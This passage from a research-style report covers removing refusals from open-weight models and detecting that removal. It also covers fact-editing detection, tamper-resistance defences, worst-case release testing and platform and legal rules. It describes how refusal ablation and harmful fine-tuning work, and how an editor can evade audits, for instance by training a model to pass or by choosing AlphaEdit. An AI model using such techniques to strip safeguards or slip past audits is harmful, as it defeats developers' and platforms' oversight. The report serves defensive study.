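If a change has three pieces of sizes 3, 1 and 1, the largest piece's share of the total squared size is 9/11, or about 0.82. Refusal ablation changes a matrix by $a\,dd^{\top}W$, which has rank one, so a plain ablation has only one piece and a share of exactly 1. Harmless fine-tuning usually spreads its changes over more pieces.

Each number can be used to correct errors from the other. The activation gap is measured along a single direction, so it can miss edits that remove refusal along several directions, as edits made with Heretic can. It can also miss edits to reasoning models, where refusal may be determined only while the model writes out its reasoning. In both cases the weight change remains concentrated in a few pieces, and $E_1$ stays high.

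However, $E_1$ is high after any concentrated change, including a helpful one. After Hurtado trained an ablated model to refuse again, the model declined every harmful request in the test, but $E_1$ was still 1.0. Only the activation gap shows whether the change removed refusal or added it.

Hurtado combined the two numbers by expressing each in standard deviations from the average of a comparison group, reversing the sign of $\rho$, and adding them. The test set contained 57 public checkpoints without refusals and 37 harmless ones, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and DeepSeek's Qwen-based models. The harmless ones were 26 fine-tunes, 9 merges and 2 instruction-trained models.

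| Measure | AUROC | Altered checkpoints found | Harmless checkpoints flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Rank-one share | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The combined score ranked about 2,000 of the 57 × 37 = 2,109 possible pairs correctly.

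To flag a checkpoint, an auditor also needs a cutoff. Hurtado set the cutoff using all but one of the model families, tested it on the family left out, and repeated this for each family. The last three columns of the table come from these held-out tests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered checkpoints flagged and the share of harmless ones passed.

These are good results for a quick check, but the test was small and in some ways easy. Hurtado excluded 14 checkpoints that still refused, so the results don't cover edits that only partly worked. The harmless group contained no quantised copies or models with strengthened refusals, both of which could trigger false alarms. With only 37 harmless checkpoints in the test, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%.

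### What an 11% false-positive rate means on a large hub

More than half of the checkpoints in Hurtado's test were altered, but the share on the Hub is far smaller. Sokhansanj's search found 8,608 repositories of modified models, and Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models of all kinds, which suggests a share of about 0.46%.

Suppose a platform audits 10,000 uploads and 46 of them have lost their refusals. At the held-out rates, the audit finds about 41 of the 46. It also flags 11% of the other 9,954, which is about 1,095 harmless models. The share of flags that are correct is

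$$\frac{41}{41 + 1{,}095} \approx 3.6\%$$

or about one in 28. If 1% of uploads were altered, about one flag in 13 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the original share, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4%. A test with 37 harmless checkpoints couldn't confirm such a low rate even if it produced no false alarms at all.

The calculation is rough because many models on the Hub process images or sound and wouldn't need this audit. The share is higher among derivatives of chat models. If it were 10%, nearly half of the flags would be correct. Selecting models with names like "uncensored" would also raise the share, but it wouldn't help a platform, since their publishers have already said what they did.

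A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model, as Hurtado recommends. The absence of a flag is more informative, because only about five of the roughly 8,860 uploads that pass in this example have lost their refusals.

### An edit that leaves no trace in activations

Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a faster scanner that uses only a model's activations. It measures how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless requests are, in standard deviations. A score above 3.5 passes, and a score below 2 suggests that the model has no safety training. This check needs no reference model, but a stricter one compares the direction of separation with that of a clean original. The model fails the stricter check if the similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%.

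Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion weights: seven ordinary chat models, two pretrained models, and five models that had been ablated or fine-tuned to comply. Each model also received 20 harmful requests. The results suggest four kinds of modification, counting the absence of safety training as one.

| Kind of modification | Example | Separation | Harmful requests complied with | Check without a reference | Check against the original |
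|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training missing or filtered out | Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | 95% | Caught | Caught |
| Ablation that weakens the separation | Ablated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | 93% | Warning | Caught |
| Ablation that mainly turns the direction | Ablated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | 100% | Missed | Doubtful |
| Fine-tuning that changes only behaviour | DarkIdol, from Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | 97% | Missed | Missed |

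Messenger counts the ablated Gemma as caught by the check against the original. But at the layer the scanner would normally use, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The similarity fell below 0.8 only at some other layers.

DarkIdol is the more serious problem for this approach. It complied with nearly every request, yet its activations separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as the original model's did at every layer Messenger examined. Messenger suspects that the fine-tuning changed only the last stages of the computation, although the publisher hasn't documented it. Alternatively, the scanner may be detecting DarkIdol's recognition of harm, which Zhao and colleagues found can persist after a model stops refusing.

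Messenger also set the scanner's cutoffs using 13 models at a time and tested them on the fourteenth. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71%. Two of the four errors are arguably due to the labels. In one, the scanner put Mistral-7B-Instruct, an official chat model, in the lowest category, and the model did comply with 95% of the harmful requests. The measurements are noisy because each rests on only 16 pairs of requests. For 26 of the 42 scores, the margin of error included the pass mark.

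The scanner did worse on Hurtado's larger set, finding 35% of the altered checkpoints without a reference and 42% with one. Hurtado was testing a competing method, but Messenger's own misses are consistent with these results.

Activation measurements have the advantage that they can still work after a model is compressed. When Messenger rounded Llama 3.1's weights to 4 bits, the separation fell only from 5.67 to 5.42. Hurtado's rank-one share would probably fall more, because rounding adds small changes throughout the matrix, which reduces the largest piece's share.

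### Detecting, tracing and reversing edited facts

Neither tool checks for planted facts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains a simple classifier that does. For a given question, the classifier uses the model's last-layer activations and the probabilities of its 1,000 most likely next tokens to predict whether the answer comes from an edit. This can work because ROME tends to make a model assign unusually high probability to the new answer. The classifier needed only 126 training examples, half of them edited.

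The classifier detected ROME edits much more reliably than MEND edits. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts it flagged, was 91% to 98% for ROME and 54% to 81% for MEND. Guessing scores about 50% on this task. A classifier trained on edits to the original model also worked on a fine-tuned version of it, which matters because a recipient won't have a list of known edits to train one on.

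But the recipient has to supply the suspect facts and know which editing method to train the classifier for. The ROME results also imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts on the easiest dataset. At that rate, someone who checked 10,000 facts to find a single planted one would get about 140 false alarms.

In their study of tracing and reversing edits, Youssef and colleagues read the planted answer from the weights, so they don't need a list. They make 600 edits of their own to a copy of the model. For each edit, they insert the edited matrix, feed in the same meaningless input, and train another part of the network to output the planted answer. When they then insert a new edited matrix, the trained network outputs that matrix's planted answer.

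The table compares this with the classifier and with the repair described earlier, which removes the largest pieces of the edited matrix. The ranges cover different models.

| Editing method | Recognising an edited fact (F1) | Reading the planted answer from the weights | Restoring the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% | 91–99% | 63–94% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% | 66–91% | 55–75% |
| MEND | 54–81% | Over 99% | Over 70% |
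| AlphaEdit | Not tested | 2–3% | 64–81% |

MEND's edits were hard to recognise from the model's answers but easy to read from its weights, so a cautious recipient would check both. Tracing almost completely failed on AlphaEdit, which makes the new answer less prominent. Repairing AlphaEdit's edits meant removing 475 pieces of each edited matrix in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, compared with at most 15 for ROME. Youssef and colleagues found those numbers by checking how many original answers came back, which a recipient could do only if they already knew those answers.

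Tracing also recovers only the false answer that someone planted, such as "Paris", and not the question it answers. A separate classifier predicted the type of fact, such as a birthplace or an employer. On Llama 3 it was right 92% of the time with two types to choose from, but only 27% with 30 types.

The recipient has to suspect an edit before doing any of this. In GPT2-XL, a ROME edit makes the rows of the matrix noticeably alike, but in Llama 3 it doesn't. A more general test removes the matrix's largest pieces one after another and counts how many different continuations the model gives for the same unrelated text. Llama 3 averaged 1.84 continuations with an edit and 1.36 without. The difference is real but probably too small to show whether a particular checkpoint was edited.

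Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that different fact edits depend on many of the same weights. They trained a single mask, a list of positions to set to zero, on a large set of edits and then applied it to new ones. Zeroing 10% of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL made the original answer more probable than the planted one for 82% of new ROME edits. The figure was 79% on a Llama model and 68% on a Qwen model. For MEMIT edits, it was between 70% and 78%.

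The edit can't have erased the original knowledge if so much of it comes back. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT add a strong signal that later layers attend to instead of the original fact. When they applied the mask before editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This mechanism also helps explain why edited models rarely use a planted fact in multi-step reasoning. However, the mask can disturb the model slightly. On Llama, it made ordinary text a little harder to predict than the ROME edit had.

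### Trusted references and determined owners

Hurtado's audit depends on the reference being genuine. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake may not matter much. When Hurtado compared an ablated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained version instead of the original chat model, the rank-one share fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the edit. But a deliberately false reference makes the result worthless, so a platform can't let uploaders choose their own. A developer's signature can establish which original to compare a derivative with, although it can't authenticate the derivative itself.

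Passing the audit also doesn't certify a checkpoint whose publisher has a reason to cheat. Hurtado showed that someone with full access to a model's weights can train it to pass. The resulting Qwen model got a harmless score but gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful requests in a held-out test. It kept nearly all of its general knowledge and most of its arithmetic ability. This was one small model, and there was no sign in six ordinary fine-tunes that this happens by accident.

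Most publishers of uncensored models label them openly, so the audit is probably most useful when that label has been lost, for example when a company renames an edited model before selling access to it. The evidence on AlphaEdit suggests that someone who plants facts in a model can evade one kind of detection just by choosing the right editing method.

### Testing behaviour instead

A recipient can also ask the model harmful questions and read the answers. This needs no reference, works on compressed copies, and measures the behaviour people care about. Hurtado also relied on this method, using a model that judges answers to label the test set.

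Messenger argues that behavioural tests are slow and easy to cheat. Messenger estimates that a scan takes 10 to 40 seconds, a large public benchmark takes 30 to 60 minutes, and human testers need hours or days. A publisher can train a model to refuse well-known test questions but comply with others.

Messenger's figures support using a short behavioural test, which worked better than the scanner on these 14 models. The test's 20 harmful requests took only two or three minutes per model. All seven models that were pretrained, ablated or fine-tuned to comply answered at least 75% of them. Six of the seven official chat models answered at most 57%. The exception was Mistral, which really did lack refusals.

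The two approaches also work well together. In the example of 10,000 uploads, giving the short test only to the 1,136 flagged models would take about two days on one processor of the kind Messenger used, compared with more than two weeks for all 10,000, provided the models were of similar size.

Behavioural tests are much worse at detecting false facts and backdoors, because the tester has to guess the subject or the trigger. Comparing the checkpoint's weights with the original model's avoids this guesswork, although it may not show what a change does.

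The small firm in the earlier example can't learn much from hashes or weight comparisons, because it has a 4-bit copy. It can still ask the model a few dozen harmful questions of its own, and compare the doses the model gives for medicines users are likely to ask about with those in a medical reference. These tests wouldn't show who edited the model or how, but the firm could find the wrong dose before a user does.

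## Safeguards designed to withstand changes to the weights

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights before release. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard keeps working after someone alters those weights. Researchers have tried to increase it by removing hazardous text from the pretraining data, teaching safety during pretraining, simulating attacks during training, and making refusal harder to find and remove. Each method has either failed against some attack or not been tested against the full range of attacks.

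### A common test

Most researchers used to test their defences with their own choice of attacks, which made the results hard to compare. A review by Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while tests by other researchers show the best defences resisting several hundred. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as a reason for a common test.

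TamperBench applies nine kinds of tampering. Eight are forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth changes the model's activations as it runs. A real attacker would look for the most effective settings, so Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. They counted only results in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, a badly damaged model could count as dangerous for agreeing to harmful requests, even if its answers were useless. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they met the harmful requests.

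All 21 models in the main test, each with at most 8 billion weights, scored above 0.74 under their most damaging attack. Five of them had a published defence built in. In a smaller set of tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93, so larger size gave no protection.

Hossain and colleagues also added seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score was still at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack. Several defences fail against simple changes that their designers did not test.

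TamperBench's nine attacks don't include refusal ablation, and the study didn't examine models that lack hazardous knowledge, so evidence about both has to come from separate experiments.

### Leaving hazardous material out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without text about biological threats is hard to make dangerous. They assumed the attacker has the weights and a large collection of relevant scientific papers.

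Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for suspicious terms from a list, and about 92% of the pretraining documents pass without further checks. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to remove. This filtering takes less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For most of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues used a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged.

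Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous material, then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted learning this material for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining lasted. Their scores on unrelated tests didn't fall. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles didn't teach them the missing material either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics.

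The known weakness of filtering is that a document in the prompt can supply the missing knowledge. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

Filtering training data also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and others had trained on text filtered for general harmfulness. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. A likely reason is that detailed facts about a pathogen appear in only a few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request.

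Partially filtering pretraining data may achieve little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without this reduction.

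In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering. They use medicine as a harmless substitute for a hazardous field and remove the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. They then count how many tokens of medical papers an attacker must train the model on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

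| Model size (weights) | Filtering whole documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, the attacker needed about 20 times as much text against suppression as against filtering alone. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, though even the largest of these models is small by current standards. Suppression hardly changed the model's predictions of general text, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

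By this measure, filtering alone is weak. It failed after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. The difference probably comes mainly from what the two studies measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their vocabulary and layout, which takes little text. *Deep Ignorance* instead tested models with factual questions. Its models were also larger, and its filter covered a narrower subject.

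### Teaching safety during pretraining

Another approach keeps dangerous subjects in the pretraining text but changes how the text treats them. Maini and others did this for SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages for risk, rewrote moderately unsafe ones with more context, and turned the worst into educational articles and conversations in which an assistant refuses. The hope is that the model learns to refuse from the start, so that later training doesn't easily overwrite this behavior.

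In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. Both models received the same safety training and were then fine-tuned on school maths problems. SafeLM's harmful-compliance rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, and SmolLM2's from 2.6% to 14.2%.

However, SafeLM was much less capable, averaging 27.4% on four tests of general ability, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2. It scored 26.6% on a knowledge test with four options per question and 21.1% on a common-sense test with five, little better than guessing on both. SafeLM therefore can't show whether a capable model would keep its refusals equally well.

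Shang and colleagues tried to avoid this drawback through distillation, in which one model is trained to match another's predictions. The student model generates its own answers to safety-related prompts, and training moves its probabilities at each token closer to SafeLM's at the same position. A SmolLM2 student trained this way kept its general ability, with an average score of 48.2%. After the maths fine-tuning, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 0.2% to only 5.2%.

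SafeLM's resistance carried over less well to larger models from another family. After the same fine-tuning, a Llama student with 8 billion weights complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for a copy given only ordinary safety training. When at least a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, as in a deliberate attack, the SmolLM2 student did no better than a model with ordinary safety training. Distillation therefore looks more useful against accidental loss of refusal than against sabotage.

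Refusal ablation is a separate threat because it involves no fine-tuning. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* tested six versions of the safety-pretrained model, each with a different combination of training ingredients, and four ordinary chat models. It tested the original and ablated forms of all ten, giving each of these 20 systems 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

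The version that combined filtered text, rewritten documents, example refusals and tags marking harmful content held up best, refusing nearly as many harmful requests after ablation as before. A version with only filtering and rewriting refused the most harmful requests before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterwards. A developer who tested only unedited models could therefore have chosen one that was easy to ablate.

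The ablation in this study may have been weak. The researchers applied it with extra code as the models ran, and it had no effect on their Qwen3 model, but Glass and colleagues' edit to Qwen3-14B's weights removed most of that model's refusals. A more effective edit might also have broken the full version of the safety-pretrained model.

### Training against simulated tampering

A developer can also simulate attacks during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that its safeguard would survive. The paper applied TAR to safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests and to ones that restrict its knowledge about weapons, and described TAR as the first method to withstand the attacks in the paper's tests.

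TAR did less well in other researchers' tests. Two later studies found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for those reasons, and because it was delicate and took a lot of compute.

On TamperBench, the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case harm score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered average harm under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the same Llama model and had no effect on the other two models they tried.

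TAR's main weakness may be that a developer has to decide in advance which attacks to simulate, while an attacker can try others after release.

### Protecting refusal from ablation

Refusal ablation relies on an estimate of the refusal direction, usually the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Some defences use further training to spread refusal through more of the network, so that removing one direction doesn't remove refusal entirely. Two defences from 2026 instead interfere with the estimate.

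Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, plant a decoy. Their method, DDO, rewires a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests normally differ by 1 unit along the refusal direction, and that the decoy adds a difference of 10 units. The overlap between the attacker's estimate and the true refusal direction is then

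$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.10$$

Without the decoy, the overlap would be 1. An edit based on the misleading estimate mostly targets the decoy. A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives, so Muhamed and colleagues also tested how the edited models behaved.

After standard ablation, an unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 85.1% of harmful requests, while a copy protected with DDO complied with only 1.8%. With Heretic, the automated ablation tool, the rates were 88.7% for the unprotected model and 18% for the protected copy. Applying DDO takes about two minutes on one processor. DDO lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.1% to 66.8% and reduced the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests it answered from 94.8% to 91.6%. An extra correction raised that share to 99.2%.

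The protection was much weaker against an attacker who adapted to it, with harmful compliance of up to 65%. The best defence that relies on further training allowed 58% in the same test, so DDO was only slightly worse, and it required far less compute. DDO isn't designed to resist fine-tuning. It also assumes that the attacker can't get the original checkpoint, so it offers little protection for a model whose unprotected weights are already public.

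Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, make harmful and harmless requests look more alike along the refusal direction. They measure the separation between the two groups as

$$D = \frac{(m_h - m_b)^2}{s_h^2 + s_b^2}$$

Here $m_h$ and $m_b$ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, and $s_h^2$ and $s_b^2$ are their variances. If the averages are 10 and 2 and both variances are 4, the separation is 64/8 = 8. If training moves the averages to 6 and 5 without changing the variances, the separation falls to 1/8. The training also rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so refusal has to depend on something other than this direction.

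Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models, using five attacks, four of which edit the weights. They found that some defences appeared safe only because they had damaged the model. One brought the harm score of a small Llama model close to zero but made the model refuse 86% of harmless requests. They therefore used a combined score, the product of safety, answer quality and the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps. On average, INSEP scored 0.80, the next-best defence 0.56 and the undefended models 0.47. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP reduced the harm score after a Heretic edit from 0.85 to 0.17 and left the MMLU score unchanged.

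INSEP's lead is partly due to the main comparison running every defence at its default settings. Tuning raised one competitor's combined score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.46 to 0.76, closer to INSEP's 0.86. Brugere and colleagues didn't test harmful fine-tuning or an attacker who searches for a new direction on the protected model, and they didn't compare INSEP directly with DDO, which appeared after they had run their tests. The attackers' example requests also largely overlapped with those in INSEP's training data, which may have made the defence look stronger.

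INSEP could also make safety checks less reliable. Messenger's scanner treats a small separation between harmful and harmless requests as a sign that a model lacks safety training, so it might flag an INSEP model that refuses reliably.

### Why a higher cost is not prevention

A defence can make tampering more expensive without preventing it. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two processors. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs about $100. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle, because the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Text with truly dangerous instructions may be even harder to assemble.

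The same applies to DETER. Its largest model needed 20 times as much medical text as a filtered model, but this was still only about 0.01% of the amount of text used in pretraining.

Sharing modified models weakens the deterrent further. Suppose a defence raises the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $100 to $10,000. If one person pays this and uploads the result, others can use it without paying to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues also note that a single modification can give many people access to a compromised model. A higher cost therefore helps most when few people have the skill or money to attack the model and those who do are unlikely to publish the result.

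A modest defence can be more useful against accidents than against attacks, because a firm that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes isn't trying to defeat the safeguards. On TamperBench, a defence called CRL made almost no difference under malicious attacks, but it lowered average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

### Testing the worst case before release

Safeguards may fail, so a developer also needs to know how dangerous a model would be without them. Wallace and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss are the clearest published example of how to assess this. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could train the model further but not build a comparable one from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods.

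The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell close to zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The biology version trained with a web browser, and the cybersecurity version trained on hacking puzzles in a simulated computer system.

OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already placed below its "High" capability threshold. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training helped little, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results before the company concluded that gpt-oss stayed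 below the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what other open models already offered. Their modified version was generally the best open model in biology, but often by small margins. They had not given the other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

A better attacker could get more out of the model than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues accept that their training data were limited and their software tools simple, and that further pretraining on the biology text OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. Attackers can also use methods developed after the test, because the weights remain available. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its result was probably a good estimate of what they could do in 2025, but it is a weaker guide to what they could do several years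 later.

Comparing each release only with existing open models can also hide gradual increases in risk, because a series of slightly more capable models could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set more cautious thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers can't count on controls after release. Such thresholds could leave room for later improvements in attack methods, though it is unclear how much room is enough.

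## Platform rules, licences and law

Suppose the care app in the first section's invented example tells someone the wrong dose. Five parties contributed to that answer: the company that trained the model, the consultant who edited it, the hobbyist who compressed it, the site that hosted both copies, and the firm that built the app. In late 2026, European law gives clear duties to the model's original developer and the app's maker, but few to the consultant, the hobbyist or the host unless the model makes sexual images of real people.

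### What a licence can do

A developer can attach conditions to the weights it releases, even though it can't recall the weights later. The table compares the terms of three models that people often edit.

| | Llama 3.3 (Meta) | Gemma 3 (Google) | gpt-oss (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own | Google's own | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Name of a derivative | Must begin with "Llama" | No required name | No required name |
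| What a redistributor must include | The licence and an attribution notice | The terms, the use restrictions and a notice that files have changed | The licence and a notice that files have changed |
| Prohibited uses | A long list, which includes removing safety measures | A long list, which includes getting round safety filters | Only illegal ones, under a short separate policy |

Meta's and Google's terms both appear to forbid refusal ablation. Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss, permits it and requires editors to state that they changed the files, but not what they changed or why. An editor could therefore comply fully without telling later users about the ablation.

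A re-uploaded copy remains subject to the original terms, because an uploader can't give away rights that the developer kept. But those terms often get lost, because the uploader fills in the licence field on the new page and the weights don't show which licence applies. Laufer and colleagues found that declared licences tend to shift from restrictive commercial ones on parent models to permissive ones on their derivatives, often in breach of the parent's terms.

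Enforcement is also difficult. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program calculates them. If it doesn't, the terms are only a contract, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published their prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users a reason when enforcing them. The survey dates from 2023 and includes closed models, whose developers can at least close a user's account.

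### When an editor becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the European market. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce those risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

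The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, so the Commission issued guidelines on this in 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it happens only when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into training the original:

$$C_{\text{edit}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

Here $C$ counts arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, that gives

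$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

One-third of this is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Automated refusal ablation can take as little as a few minutes, as WXXI News reports. Suppose it takes ten minutes on a processor that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, about the top speed of a common data-centre chip. The edit then uses at most

$$600 \times 10^{15} = 6 \times 10^{17}$$

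operations, which is 400,000 times too few. The processor would have to run for more than seven years to reach the threshold. On the same assumption, even the 17-hour fine-tuning attack on two processors in the previous section would fall short by a factor of about 2,000.

If an editor can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. The ten-minute edit would need more than 50,000 times as much compute to reach even the lower threshold. Quantisation also takes little compute, so the hobbyist doesn't become a provider either. The host doesn't either, because the guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model to an online repository as its provider.

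The one-third rule doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) doesn't list it among the main changes in the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act that July. But the threshold is only an indication, and the guidelines aren't legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Compute indicates reasonably well how much new ability someone could have trained into a model, but it is a poor measure of how much less safe they have made it. The guidelines' underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a highly capable model's refusals appears to meet that test by changing its risk, since doing so sharply raised compliance with dangerous biology requests in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments.

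The Commission already limits the duties of most modifiers who cross the threshold to documenting their own changes. That duty is light enough that it could reasonably apply to smaller edits too, though the Commission could object that a lower threshold would burden the many people who fine-tune models harmlessly. It would have required the consultant to pass the edit log along. Extending the duty would require changing the present rules, which exempt most freely licensed models from documentation.

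The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess the model's risks throughout its life. A ten-minute edit to remove refusals is easy to foresee, so the assessment should arguably include tests without them, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from modified copies. Responsibility for a modified copy would have passed to someone else only if they had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

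### What Hugging Face bans and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy applies to models as well as text and pictures. The copy archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* is dated 10 April 2025, and the archive had recorded no change by late October 2026. The policy bans sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and content designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend or close accounts. According to ConductAtlas, the company can also act case by case on new risks that the listed categories don't clearly cover.

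Removing a model's refusals is not in itself one of these categories. One clause comes closer, as it requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that someone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' label for the clause suggests that it applies only to users in Australia. A publisher of ablated models would find it hard to comply, since removing refusals makes a model more likely to answer requests for such material.

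The ban on attack tools has had uneven results. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the online publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in early October Hugging Face removed an ablated version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. In November the same account still offered another ablated GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions to get the files. Other publishers still advertised models for offensive hacking, and one said its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

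The company seems to judge these models mainly by how their publishers describe them, and not consistently. A publisher can get round such a rule by renaming a model without changing its weights. But there is often little else to judge by, because the same weights could serve a security tester or a criminal. Under *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub similarly considers how a project is configured and marketed when judging software that makes abusive sexual images or extremist propaganda.

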